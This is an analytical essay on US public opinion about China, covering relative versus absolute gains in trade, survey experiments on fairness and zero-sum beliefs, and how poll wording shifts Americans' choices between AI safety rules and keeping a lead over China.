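In *Fair Share?*, Brutger and Rathbun (2021) used a national survey experiment to test whether Americans apply such standards impartially. They found that Americans thought a deal much more unfair when the United States came off worse than when its partner did, and they called this "asymmetric fairness".

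This pattern differs from putting a constant weight on the rival's gain. Suppose the United States gains 10 from each of three deals. One person subtracts half of any amount by which China's gain exceeds America's, and nothing when America is level or ahead. Another person, with an r of 0.5, subtracts half of everything China gains.

| China's gain | Value to the person who minds falling behind | Value to the person with r = 0.5 |
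|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

Both people dislike the deal that gives China 20. Equal gains would satisfy the first person, but the second would still like China to get less. The two would look alike in many experiments, which compare only a deal that favours China with some vaguer alternative.

Asymmetric fairness would help to explain two results from Yeung and Quek's trade-war experiment. Respondents disliked gaining less than China, but their support for import limits fell when the limits put the United States further ahead. People who object only to falling behind have no reason to want a bigger lead, and sympathy for the Chinese citizens who would lose could then account for the drop in support.

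The asymmetry also raises doubt about the motive, because people who complain of unfairness only when they lose out may be describing self-interest as fairness. Mutz and Lee's respondents also meant different things by "fair". When asked what they had been thinking about, many mentioned fairness and what people deserve, but some thought a policy unfair because it did too little for the trading partner, while one wrote that the American people "deserve more". Someone who believes Americans deserve more might find equal terms unfair to the United States.

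Ideas of fairness may also vary between groups of Americans. ProMarket's *How Race Shapes Americans' Views of Fairness and Trade* (2026) describes a reanalysis of Brutger and Rathbun's data on 2,674 white and Black respondents. The researchers argue that white Americans' social networks tend to encourage a belief that existing arrangements are fair, while Black Americans' networks sustain doubts that institutions are neutral, and that these beliefs carry over to trade. They expected Black Americans to worry less about the United States falling behind its trading partner. If they are right, the national average partly reflects the outlook of the white majority.

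### Believing that one side must lose

People with zero-sum beliefs, like half of the Americans in Mutz and Lee's survey, assume that a gain for China is a loss for the United States. In principle, evidence that Americans benefit too should change their minds.

Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2026) gave people that kind of evidence in *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?* They surveyed about 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022. Randomly chosen groups read three or four sentences about a research finding, with a graph. Some read that imports from China had hurt American manufacturing workers. Others read that these imports had led the United States to specialise in services, which added to the total number of American jobs. Others read that imports from China had come with lower prices, and from 2020 some read that tariffs had raised prices. A comparison group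 read nothing.

The text about lost manufacturing jobs made people more protectionist, but so did the texts about the benefits of trade and the cost of tariffs. Their effect was a third to a half as large, and it appeared in every round of the survey. It remained when the researchers removed the word "China", or the word "cheaper", which might have suggested poor quality.

Alfaro and colleagues think the texts reminded people of worries they already had. The effect came from two groups. People who spent little time on the text may have taken in the topic more than the argument. Republicans who paid attention seem to have held more firmly to their views when they met evidence against them. Democrats, by contrast, became less protectionist after reading about the benefits. The researchers also asked people who had chosen import limits as a favourite policy why they had done so. The reasons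 they agreed with most were that imports compete with American workers for jobs and that they worried about imports from countries such as China. Few said the information had failed to persuade them.

These answers fit a view of trade as a contest over jobs, but Alfaro and colleagues did not measure zero-sum belief directly. A Republican could react badly to the texts out of party loyalty, without any settled view about whether both countries can gain. The response to the text on tariffs is particularly hard to explain by zero-sum belief alone, because people wanted more trade restrictions after reading that restrictions came at a cost to Americans.

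Argument can change such opinions. Alfaro and colleagues contrast their results with a survey by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva. One of her instructional videos explained how trade makes firms and workers more productive, and it raised support for trade. The video took longer to watch and used an imaginary country, so viewers had more time to follow the reasoning and were less likely to think about China or their own party. People who see trade as zero-sum may need to understand how both sides can gain before they believe that both have gained.

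### Why the motive matters

Suppose a deal gives the United States 10 and China 12, and four Americans object to it.

Suppose a deal gives the United States 10 units and China 12, and two people mind that China gains more, for different reasons. The first fears China's power and expects the United States to lose half a unit in a future confrontation for every unit China gains now, so they value the deal at 10 − 6 = 4. Guarantees such as inspections or limits on military use would raise that value to 7 if they halved the expected loss, even though China would still gain 12. The second thinks the split is unfair. Guarantees would not make it fairer, but this person would accept a deal that gave each country 11. They might also accept the original deal if they learned that China had made larger concessions to get it.

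The third thinks in zero-sum terms and doesn't believe the United States will gain 10. Changing the split won't help much, because this person expects any Chinese gain to come out of America's share. They need a convincing explanation of where the American gain comes from, and Alfaro and colleagues' results suggest that a few sentences of good news could make matters worse.

The fourth person wants the United States to be ahead. Neither inspections nor equal shares would give it a lead, so only a deal from which the United States gained more would satisfy this person. If the Chinese public felt the same way about China, no division of the gains could satisfy both.

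All four would give the same answer if asked only whether they supported the original deal. An experiment could tell them apart by randomly assigning people to see the deal as it stands, with inspections, with equal shares, or with an explanation of how both countries gain. Those who would reject both the version with inspections and the version with equal shares, even though they believed America would gain, would be the ones who most wanted America to be ahead.

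## How much Americans want to stay ahead of China when no cost is named

Most polls about China are simpler than the trade experiments. Pollsters name a goal, such as limiting China's power or leading in AI, and count how many people support it. These polls can't measure r because they don't state gains or costs, but some repeat the same question over many years, so they show how fast opinion changes.

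### Cooperating with China or limiting its power

In 2006 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs began asking whether the United States should undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively work to limit the growth of its power. The Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that 53% chose cooperation in July 2025, up from 40% in 2024, while 44% chose limiting China's power. The 2025 survey covered 2,148 adults and had a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the 13-point rise is much too large to be chance.

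Support for cooperation rose most among Democrats, from 47% to 66%, and rose from 44% to 56% among independents. Only 33% of Republicans chose cooperation, which left the widest gap between the parties since the question was first asked. Support also rose more among Generation Z, the youngest adults, (from 38% to 59%) than among baby boomers (from 38% to 48%), according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China*.

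The rise continued in the July 2026 survey, in which 57% favoured cooperation and 40% favoured limiting China's power, according to *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026). Republicans were divided. Among the 61% who support Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, 63% wanted to limit China's power, but 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation. These figures imply that a little over 40% of all Republicans favoured cooperation, up from 33% a year earlier. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, found a similar trend. Most Americans still view China negatively, but fewer now call it an enemy, according to *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026).

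The Chicago Council on Global Affairs suggests several reasons for the change in 2025. Democrats may have liked competing with China less once Trump was leading the effort. Democrats and independents were also more worried about corruption and threats to democracy at home than about any foreign country, and many people blamed tariffs for higher prices.

If prices were part of the reason, some people could have changed their answer without feeling any differently about China. Suppose cooperation would give each country 5, while limiting China's power would cost China 5 and the United States nothing. A person with weight r values cooperation at 5 − 5r and limiting at 5r, and so prefers cooperation if r is below 0.5. Now suppose higher prices convince this person that limiting China also costs the United States 2. Limiting is then worth 5r − 2, so the person prefers cooperation if r is below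 0.7. Everyone with an r between 0.5 and 0.7 would switch from limiting to cooperation. But Americans also came to feel more positive about China. Their average rating of it, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), rose from 26 in 2024 to 39 in 2026, according to Kafura.

Questions with only two options also hide how many people want some of each. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* found that 60% of Americans favoured cooperating with China when possible and limiting its influence when necessary. Almost the same share of Chinese respondents felt that way about the United States. Many who choose "cooperation" or "limiting" when forced to pick one probably hold this mixed view, so a modest change in the news could change their answer.

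A May 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a centre-left think tank that advises Democrats, and Impact Research, a Democratic polling firm, found even more support for cooperation. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports that 69% wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align rather than try to stop China at every turn. The wording made this the easier answer, partly because "at every turn" makes the alternative sound unreasonable. Both countries also presumably gain where their interests align, so even someone who minds China's gains a great deal could agree. If each country gains 5, a person with weight r values the result at 5 − 5r, which is positive for any r below 1.

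The polling company YouGov gave its respondents a more neutral choice, and many had no strong view. In its May 2026 survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 35% wanted a closer relationship with China and 15% wanted a more distant one, down from 33% three years earlier. Although 54% called China unfriendly or an enemy, 48% thought that trade with China made the United States better off, and only 14% thought it made the country worse off. This is compatible with the zero-sum belief about jobs that Mutz and Lee found was common in 2013, because a person can believe that trade eliminates jobs and still think that low prices make up for it. YouGov's respondents were volunteers, so its percentages are less certain than the Chicago Council's.

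One question in the Council's 2025 survey did mention a cost, and 34% of Americans said they would significantly reduce trade with China even if this led to greater costs for consumers. In 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted supplies, 57% said so. A majority of Republicans (57%) still said so in 2025. Respondents were not told how much prices would rise, though, and they may have wanted secure supplies or American jobs more than a weaker China.

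A tough policy on China can lack majority support even when the question names no cost. In the same survey, only 38% supported higher tariffs on Chinese goods. The question did not mention prices, but after months of news about tariffs, respondents probably thought of them anyway. A ban on selling sensitive technology to China had 68% support, perhaps because few people expect to pay for it themselves.

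Americans also placed more importance on keeping their own lead than on limiting China's influence. In 2025, 58% called maintaining the American edge in high technology a very important goal, while 39% said the same of limiting China's global influence. The difference was larger among Democrats (57% and 31%) than among Republicans (68% and 58%). People can want the best technology for its benefits at home, but a wish to limit China's influence is harder to explain without some concern about what China gains.

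### Why RAND and Pew seem to disagree about AI

In the spring of 2025, RAND, an American research institute, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% answered 10 and 72% answered at least 6. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 43% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI.

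Support for American leadership was 72% in RAND's survey and 43% in Pew's little more than a year later, but the results look much closer when supporters are counted in more similar ways. RAND's 72% includes people who gave a 6, just above the middle of the scale, while Pew's 43% leaves out everyone who said "somewhat important".

| Importance of US leadership in AI | RAND, spring 2025 | Pew, June 2026 |
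|---|---|---|
| High | 44% (9 or 10) | 43% (extremely or very important) |
| Medium or high | 72% (6 to 10) | 77% (at least somewhat important) |
| Low | 15% (0 to 4) | 22% (not too or not at all important) |

This comparison is rough, because nobody knows whether a person who gave a 9 would have said "very important" to Pew. But it does show that the headline figures are not evidence that support fell. "Crucial", the word in RAND's title, is also too strong for many of the 72%, since only the 37% who gave a 10 chose the score that RAND had labelled as critical.

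The wording may have affected the answers too. Pew's respondents chose between phrases such as "very important" and "somewhat important", whereas RAND's chose a number on a scale whose top was tied to the national interest. RAND also asked about both using and developing AI, and some people may care more about whether American hospitals and firms use AI than about where companies develop it.

Opinion could also have changed between the two polls. Over roughly that period, Americans became less hostile to China and more doubtful about AI. The share who said that AI's social and political risks outweighed its benefits rose from 27% in 2025 to 39% in July 2026 (El Baz and Bach 2026, *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*). Either change might have made American leadership seem less important. RAND or Pew would have to repeat its own question to measure the effect.

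Republicans and older people care most about leading. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, called it extremely or very important. So did 56% of people aged 65 and over, but 26% of those under 30. Men (50%) were more likely than women (36%) to say so.

Many Americans think the United States is already behind China in AI, so to them leading would mean catching up rather than staying ahead. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called the two countries about equal and 33% were not sure. The belief that China is ahead is common in both parties, though somewhat more so among Democrats. It may make some people want to catch up urgently, while others may see little need to because their lives seem no worse for China's lead.

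### Does knowing AI make people want to lead?

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. The answers closely matched those about American leadership, with 38% giving a 10 and 72% at least a 6. Among people of the same sex, age group and education, those who said they were more familiar with AI applications, such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, rated American leadership as more important but were not clearly more worried about Chinese leadership.

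RAND concludes that many Americans want to lead in AI because they see opportunities in the technology, while their worry about a Chinese lead comes from a broader sense of competition with China. The first motive is a desire for absolute gains. Someone who uses AI every day may expect it to create jobs and better medicine, and want the United States to have as many of those benefits as possible. The second motive implies that learning more about AI would not reduce people's fear of a Chinese lead.

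Yet people who think AI is more powerful should also expect China to gain more from it. If they minded Chinese gains, they should have worried more about a Chinese lead. They apparently didn't, perhaps because they care little about China's gains or because they expect cooperation to bring Americans some of the benefits of Chinese AI. The scale could also explain the result, because the 38% who gave a 10 couldn't express more concern.

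RAND's results only modestly support any of these readings. Worry about China rose slightly with familiarity, so the two patterns differ in degree. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, which RAND could not assign at random. Many people who call themselves familiar with AI may work in technology or own shares in technology companies, which would give them personal reasons to want American firms to win.

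### Where competition ranks among aims for AI

A survey question about a single goal can exaggerate its importance, because respondents don't have to consider other goals. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC avoided this in September 2026 by asking 2,140 adults about several aims for the government's approach to AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

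*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed on human control, workers and innovation but differed on competition with other countries. Republicans were more interested in competing with China, but most of them (54%) still thought AI was developing too quickly, as did most Democrats (76%).

People could call every aim important, so this ranking does not show what they would give up. But if 80% rate human control highly and 48% rate competition with China highly, at least 28% must rate both highly, since the two shares add up to 128%. At least 32% must rate human control highly but not competition, and they would probably accept safety rules that reduced the United States' lead. Those who rate both highly might or might not accept such rules, and pollsters have to make them choose to find out, as Gallup and Change Research have done.

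### Wanting to lead and wanting China to be behind

A few questions come closer to measuring concern about relative gains, because they ask about China's position as well as America's. YouGov found that 53% of Americans thought US companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies, and 10% thought they should. For medical research, 39% favoured sharing and 31% opposed it. American companies would be giving away something valuable in both cases, so the cost to them can't easily explain the difference. Respondents may have thought that China could use AI research against the United States, while medical research would mainly help sick people. That would fit the explanation that people mind a rival's gains when those gains look dangerous. Others may distrust AI and not want anyone to spread it.

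In the autumn of 2026, the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Chicago Council asked Americans how they would feel if China's power equalled or surpassed that of the United States. Republicans were uncomfortable even with equality, while Democrats were split on whether they would mind it, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*. The Republican answers suggest a wish to be ahead, because people who mind only falling behind should not object to equality.

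But answers to questions about power are hard to interpret, because a country's power depends partly on how strong its rivals are. If China's armed forces became as strong as America's, the United States would be less able to defend its allies, even if its own forces were no weaker. Someone who cares only about American security, and not about outranking China, could therefore dislike equality too. The same problem affects questions about AI to the extent that people think of it as a weapon. It matters less for people who think of AI as a source of better medicine, because a Chinese cure for a disease wouldn't make American cures less effective.

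*What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) suggests that many Americans value their country's position without expecting to suffer if it declines. It reports a survey that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and YouGov ran in late 2025 with a representative sample of 1,500 adults. Three-quarters said that American power and influence in the world were important to them. Yet 62% said their own lives would not get worse if China became more powerful than the United States, and only 14% expected their lives to get much worse.

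Chivvis and colleagues infer that the public would not want to make major sacrifices to stay ahead of China. That may be right, but people do pay for things that make little difference to their own lives, such as space programmes and aid for distant disasters. Respondents who expected no personal harm might still have feared for soldiers, allies or their grandchildren. Others may have wanted the United States to be first simply because it is their country, even if a Chinese lead would change nothing in their daily lives.

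## Safety or the lead over China, and how the wording decides

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that they would let China overtake the United States. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Donald Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have all made this argument. To find out whether the public accepts it, pollsters have asked Americans to choose between safe AI and fast AI, or between safety and the lead. The share who choose safety ranges from 35% to 80%, a spread far too wide to be due to chance.

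### How far the polls disagree

Support for safety is highest when the pollster doesn't say that the United States would lose its lead. In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The word "maintain" may have raised support for the rules, because it implies that they already exist and that only the other option would change anything. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most of the people who chose safety also wanted to lead.

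Fox News (2025) did mention China in its December 2025 poll, which asked 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, what the top priority of American AI policy should be. Of these voters, 80% chose careful development to address risks within the United States, and 19% chose rapid advancement to keep a lead over China and other nations. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that a majority of every group preferred careful development, but that men, Republicans and people aged 65 and over were more likely than others to choose rapid advancement.

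The polling company Change Research went further by telling voters that the United States might lose its lead if it adopted stricter rules. Swartz reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters still preferred the stricter rules in April 2026. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages, so the majority could be narrow or wide.

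In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that favours more cautious AI development, told 1,007 likely voters that some leaders wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors and that some officials feared security risks. Of these voters, 69% preferred more safety review and 19% preferred helping American companies develop AI quickly (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

Other pollsters found much less support for safety. In a Napolitan News Service (2026) poll, 43% of voters said light regulation of AI companies was a bigger risk than strict regulation that might let China take the lead. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

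The research company Public First asked American adults to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if other countries took the lead. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, May 2024) reports that 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development.

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Safety / speed or lead / unsure | By party |
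|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup with SCSP, in Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or speed with fewer rules | 80 / 9 / 11 | Rules: Democrats 88, Republicans 79, independents 79 |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid advancement "to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" | 80 / 19 / 1 | Majorities for care in both parties, larger among Democrats |
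| Change Research, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or not | Majority for rules | More Republicans for rules than against |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | "Focus more on AI safety review" or "Focus more on AI opportunity" | 69 / 19 / 12 | Review: Democrats 74, Republicans 62, independents 70 |
| Napolitan News Service | 1,000 registered voters, March 2026 | Bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict regulation that "might allow countries like China" to lead | 43 / 33 / 23 | – |
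| Politico, in Goddard | Americans, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind | Split | Trump voters more concerned with the lead |
| Public First, in Dupont and colleagues | US adults, published May 2024 | Responsible development, even if "letting other countries like China take the lead", or the frontier | 35 / 43 / 22 | Right-leaning people slightly more for the frontier |

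Undecided people explain little of the spread between the polls. Fox News interviewed most of its sample by telephone, and 1% said they didn't know, while almost a quarter of Napolitan's online sample were unsure. Among people who picked a side, the share choosing safety still varied widely, from 90% for Gallup, 81% for Fox News and 78% for the AI Policy Institute to 57% for Napolitan and 45% for Public First.

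### The same question before and after a warning about China

These polls differ in date, sample and wording, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. A survey that asks the same people the same question twice avoids part of this problem. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (America's New Majority Project, 2024) reports such a survey, which the polling company McLaughlin & Associates ran in May 2024 with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich.

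The 2,000 registered voters first said whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. They then read that slower American development might put China and its Communist Party in first place, and said whether that or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Next, they said whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep agreements limiting AI, and then answered the first question again.

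| Group | Fast development, before and after | Limits, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 19% → 33% | 66% → 50% |
| Republicans | 19% → 35% | 66% → 50% |
| Democrats | 24% → 36% | 64% → 50% |
| Independents | 14% → 26% | 67% → 51% |
| Generation Z | 34% → 35% | 55% → 53% |
| Millennials | 25% → 33% | 60% → 50% |
| Generation X | 16% → 36% | 65% → 46% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% → 30% | 73% → 52% |

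The warning about China raised support for fast development by 14 points, which is too much to be chance in a sample of this size. But support for limits was still 17 points higher.

The design can't show that the prospect of a Chinese lead caused the whole shift. No comparison group answered the question twice without reading about China, and some people may change their answers just because they are asked again. The question about trust may also have made limits look worse, because an agreement that China ignored would hold back only the United States. But a desire to seem consistent would discourage people from changing their answers, making the shift smaller.

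When asked to compare the two dangers, 43% of respondents said a Chinese lead was the greater risk and 36% said rapid American development was. Only 33% then chose the fastest development, so at least a tenth of the sample saw a Chinese lead as the greater danger but still didn't want to go as fast as possible. Perhaps they thought that the United States could limit AI and stay ahead, or that it shouldn't run one risk to avoid another.

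Older people reacted far more than younger ones. Support for fast development rose 20 percentage points among Generation X and 16 among baby boomers and their elders, but one point among Generation Z. The Generation Z figure is imprecise because only about 300 respondents were under 30, but it is plausible. Just 23% of Generation Z considered a Chinese lead the greater risk, and Pew Research Center found two years later that older people cared most about leading in AI.

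The warning worked almost as well on Democrats as on Republicans. In September 2026, the Politico poll found that Trump's voters in particular prioritised the lead over China. The argument may have become more partisan after Trump adopted it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the president has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. But the two polls asked different questions, so they can't show that the parties have moved apart.

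### Whether the lead is certain to go

Public First described responsible development as "letting" China and other countries take the lead, which sounds like a deliberate surrender. Change Research and Napolitan said only that this "might" happen, which leaves each respondent to decide how likely it is. The difference could matter a great deal to someone who cares only about American interests. Suppose they think safety rules are worth 4 to the United States and the lead is worth 10. They should reject the rules if the rules would certainly end the lead, but accept them if the chance is 30%, because the expected loss is then 3.

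This would explain why Public First found the least support for safety. But Politico also described falling behind as only a possibility, and its respondents were still split. Public First's poll is also older than most of the others, and worry about AI has grown. In Fox News polls, the share of people who were extremely or very concerned about AI rose from 56% in May 2023 to 63% in December 2025. Some people who chose the frontier in 2024 might now choose responsible development if asked the same question.

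### Whether the pollster mentions China

Fox News asked a similar question in May 2026 without mentioning China. Of 1,002 registered voters, 80% wanted regulation to put the public interest first and 19% wanted it to promote innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The percentages were the same in December, when the rapid development option mentioned China. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters that September, offered only the words "safety" and "innovation" and found 76% for safety and 12% for innovation. Among Republicans, the figures were 73% and 18%. Just naming China in one option doesn't seem to reduce support for safety much.

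The totals in the two Fox News polls matched, but the difference between age groups reversed. In December, when Fox News mentioned China, voters under 30 were more cautious than those aged 65 and over. In May they were less cautious, with 66% putting the public interest first, compared with 88% of the oldest group. Similarly, in the 2024 survey for America's New Majority Project, older people favoured limits most strongly until they read about China. The mention of China may therefore have drawn some older voters towards speed in December, and something else about the wording may have made younger voters more cautious, but the two questions differed in too many ways to be sure.

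What respondents read about China probably matters more than whether the question mentions China at all. Fox News gave competition with China as a reason to develop AI quickly but did not say that careful development would put China ahead, so a voter could choose care and still expect the United States to lead. Voters in the 2024 survey read that slowing down could make China the leader, and many changed their answers.

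The AI Policy Institute also asked about shared international safety standards, in a question that included an opponents' argument mentioning China. The standards had 55% support, less than any of the eight forms of federal oversight in the same survey. But people may like international standards less than American ones for reasons unrelated to China.

These polls don't show whether Americans would react less strongly to a country other than China taking the lead, because no pollster asked a random subset of respondents about a different rival.

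### "Rules" and "slowing down"

People can support rules without believing they have to give up much. A slowdown sounds like a bigger sacrifice because it affects everything AI companies do, including work that isn't dangerous.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, tested messages about data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on. Respondents read the argument that building more of them would help the economy and keep the United States competitive with countries like China. A reply that companies should pay their fair share and build in a way that protects consumers and the environment had a net rating of +44. A reply calling for the country to slow or stop construction had a net rating of +4.

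Much of that gap could come from the promise to make technology companies pay, which has little to do with speed. Data centres also raise worries about electricity bills that don't apply to every AI rule. Still, the comparison suggests that some Americans who accept the case for competing with China also want rules but would reject a halt.

In Gallup's survey, 80% of respondents accepted slower development to keep the rules, so slowness alone can't be what puts people off. Gallup did not tell them that another country would pull ahead as a result. Public First and Politico combined slowing down with falling behind, and support for safety was much lower.

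### What happens when people can avoid the extremes

None of the polls in the first table offered a middle option, such as rules designed to preserve the American lead. Public First offered a particularly stark choice: develop AI rapidly and have the world's most powerful systems, or let someone else take the lead. People who wanted moderately fast development with some protections had to pick whichever seemed less bad or say they didn't know, as 22% did.

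The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much a middle option can matter. When respondents had to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them without AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When another question offered data centres with safety requirements and other protections as the alternative to the ban, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centres. Nearly a fifth of the sample thus chose the ban in the first question without firmly wanting one.

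The "careful development" answer in the Fox News survey may have worked as a middle option. It does not rule out building powerful AI or staying ahead, and few voters would admit to wanting careless development. Someone who wants the United States to lead by a small margin, with good safety tests, could easily choose it.

An earlier AI Policy Institute poll had a similar weakness. As TIME reported in 2024, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so it appealed to people worried about China as well as people worried about AI. In another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions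 and testing, while 23% wanted to outpace China as fast as possible. The 50% were not agreeing to give up the lead, because the option they chose was worded as if the United States already had an advantage it could use. Daniel Colson, the Institute's director, concluded that the public wanted a third way between stopping AI and giving industry free rein.

### The lead against something other than safety

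Voters can prefer safety to the lead and still value the lead. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 71% said it was more important to keep powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintain the country's strategic advantage than to give AI developers the freedom to innovate, while 17% chose developers' freedom. The same voters preferred safety review to faster development by 69% to 19%. They apparently value the lead more than AI companies' freedom, and safety more than speed, so quoting either result alone could give a misleading picture of what they want.

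Change Research found the same mixture a year earlier, according to Swartz. In March 2025 a majority of 2,299 registered voters, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive globally. But a majority, again in both parties, also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development. These voters may have hoped that restricting Chinese AI would let the United States restrict its own without losing its lead.

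### Who pays for the polls

Many of these polls are sponsored by organisations that want something from the government, and the sponsors choose the wording. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, support for federal oversight was highest, at 78%, for regulation to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The alternative was no regulation at all, which 8% chose. Support was lowest, at 59%, for safety tests by government experts, but respondents to that question also read that critics feared such tests would slow American AI development. The proposals differ, so the criticism may not explain the gap. Still, the range shows that a sponsor can get quite different headline figures for federal oversight depending on the question it chooses.

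America's New Majority Project, on the other side, used wording likely to raise fears about China. It named the Chinese Communist Party and asked which danger threatened "the safety of the American people". On its website, the group explains how to use the results, noting that the threat of a Chinese lead can soften support for AI restrictions, but it acknowledges that rapid development is still a minority position.

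Advocates can also stretch a neutral pollster's result. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites Gallup's 80% in a memo describing strong public demand for a crackdown on technology companies. Gallup asked only about maintaining rules and did not specify which ones. Many people who want to keep existing protections may not want a crackdown.

A survey result deserves more trust when it is inconvenient for the sponsor. SCSP exists to promote American competitiveness, yet its survey with Gallup produced one of the strongest results in favor of safety. America's New Majority Project likewise reported a two-thirds majority for limits on AI before its warning about China.

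The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has warned against barring states from regulating AI, asked voters whether they agreed with a statement by David Sacks that the United States must do everything it can to help its companies win, partly by removing red tape. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, report that 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. Even in a survey by critics of the industry, more voters supported the language of winning than opposed it, at least when the possible downsides of winning weren't mentioned.

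### What a majority for safety says about r

A person who cared only about the gap between the two countries might still accept a rule that could let China get ahead, depending on what they think would happen without the rule.

Suppose three people agree that with strict rules the United States would gain 8 from AI and China would gain 10. They also agree that without the rules China would gain only 4, because the United States would keep the lead and most of the customers. They disagree about what unregulated AI would do to the United States.

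| Expected American gain without rules | Reason | Prefers the rules if |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The lead is useful but accidents are costly | r is below one-third |
| 0 | Accidents would cancel out the benefits | r has any value from 0 to 1 |
| 9 | The lead is worth more than the safety | never, even if r is 0 |

For the first person, the rules are worth 8 − 10r and their absence is worth 6 − 4r, so we can tell from their answer whether r is above or below a third. The second person would choose the rules even if they minded every Chinese gain as much as an American loss, and the third would reject the rules even if they didn't mind China's gains at all. A poll counts the second person as a supporter of safety and the third as a supporter of the lead, although the second could be far more hostile to China than the third.

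Fear of AI is now common enough to affect the results. In a September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People with that fear may choose safety over the lead even if they care a great deal about who is ahead. One man who chose responsible development in Public First's survey wrote that China was a threat, but that the United States could deal with it better than with "the threat of AI amok".

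Other respondents may have chosen safety because they didn't think the US had a lead to lose. Pew Research Center found that many Americans think China is already ahead in AI. A warning that rules might let China take the lead should have little effect on them, though some may fear falling further behind.

A majority for safety shows that most respondents do not put the lead above everything else. If they understood the choice and believed that rules could mean losing the lead, it also shows that any weight they give to China's gain is too small to outweigh the safety they expect. This limits r for people who expect moderate benefits from safety, but hardly limits it for people who expect AI to be disastrous. The polls don't record those expectations, so we can't use the majority to calculate a numerical limit on r.

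A preference for the lead is just as ambiguous. According to Dupont and colleagues, the people who chose the frontier mostly cited the danger of letting countries such as China get ahead. One expected China to use better AI to cripple American systems, which is an instrumental reason. Another hoped that AI would produce things that save lives, which is a wish for an absolute gain. A third wrote "Don't want China ahead in anything", which comes closest to valuing the lead for its own sake. Public First selected these comments for publication, so they illustrate the motives but don't show how common each one is.

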